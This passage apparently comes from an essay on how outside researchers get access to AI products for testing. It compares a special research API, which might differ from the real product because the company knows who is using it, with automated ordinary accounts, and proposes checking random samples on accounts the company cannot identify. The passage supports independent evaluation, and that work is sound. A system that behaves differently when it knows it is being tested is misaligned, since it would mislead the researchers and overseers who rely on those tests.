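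A separate service for researchers might also differ from the real product, by accident or because the company knows who is using it. If researchers were allowed to automate ordinary accounts, they could test the real product more directly, but they would have less control over what reaches the model.

The two kinds of access would work better together. Researchers could run most of a test through the special API and check a random sample on ordinary accounts that the company can't identify as theirs.
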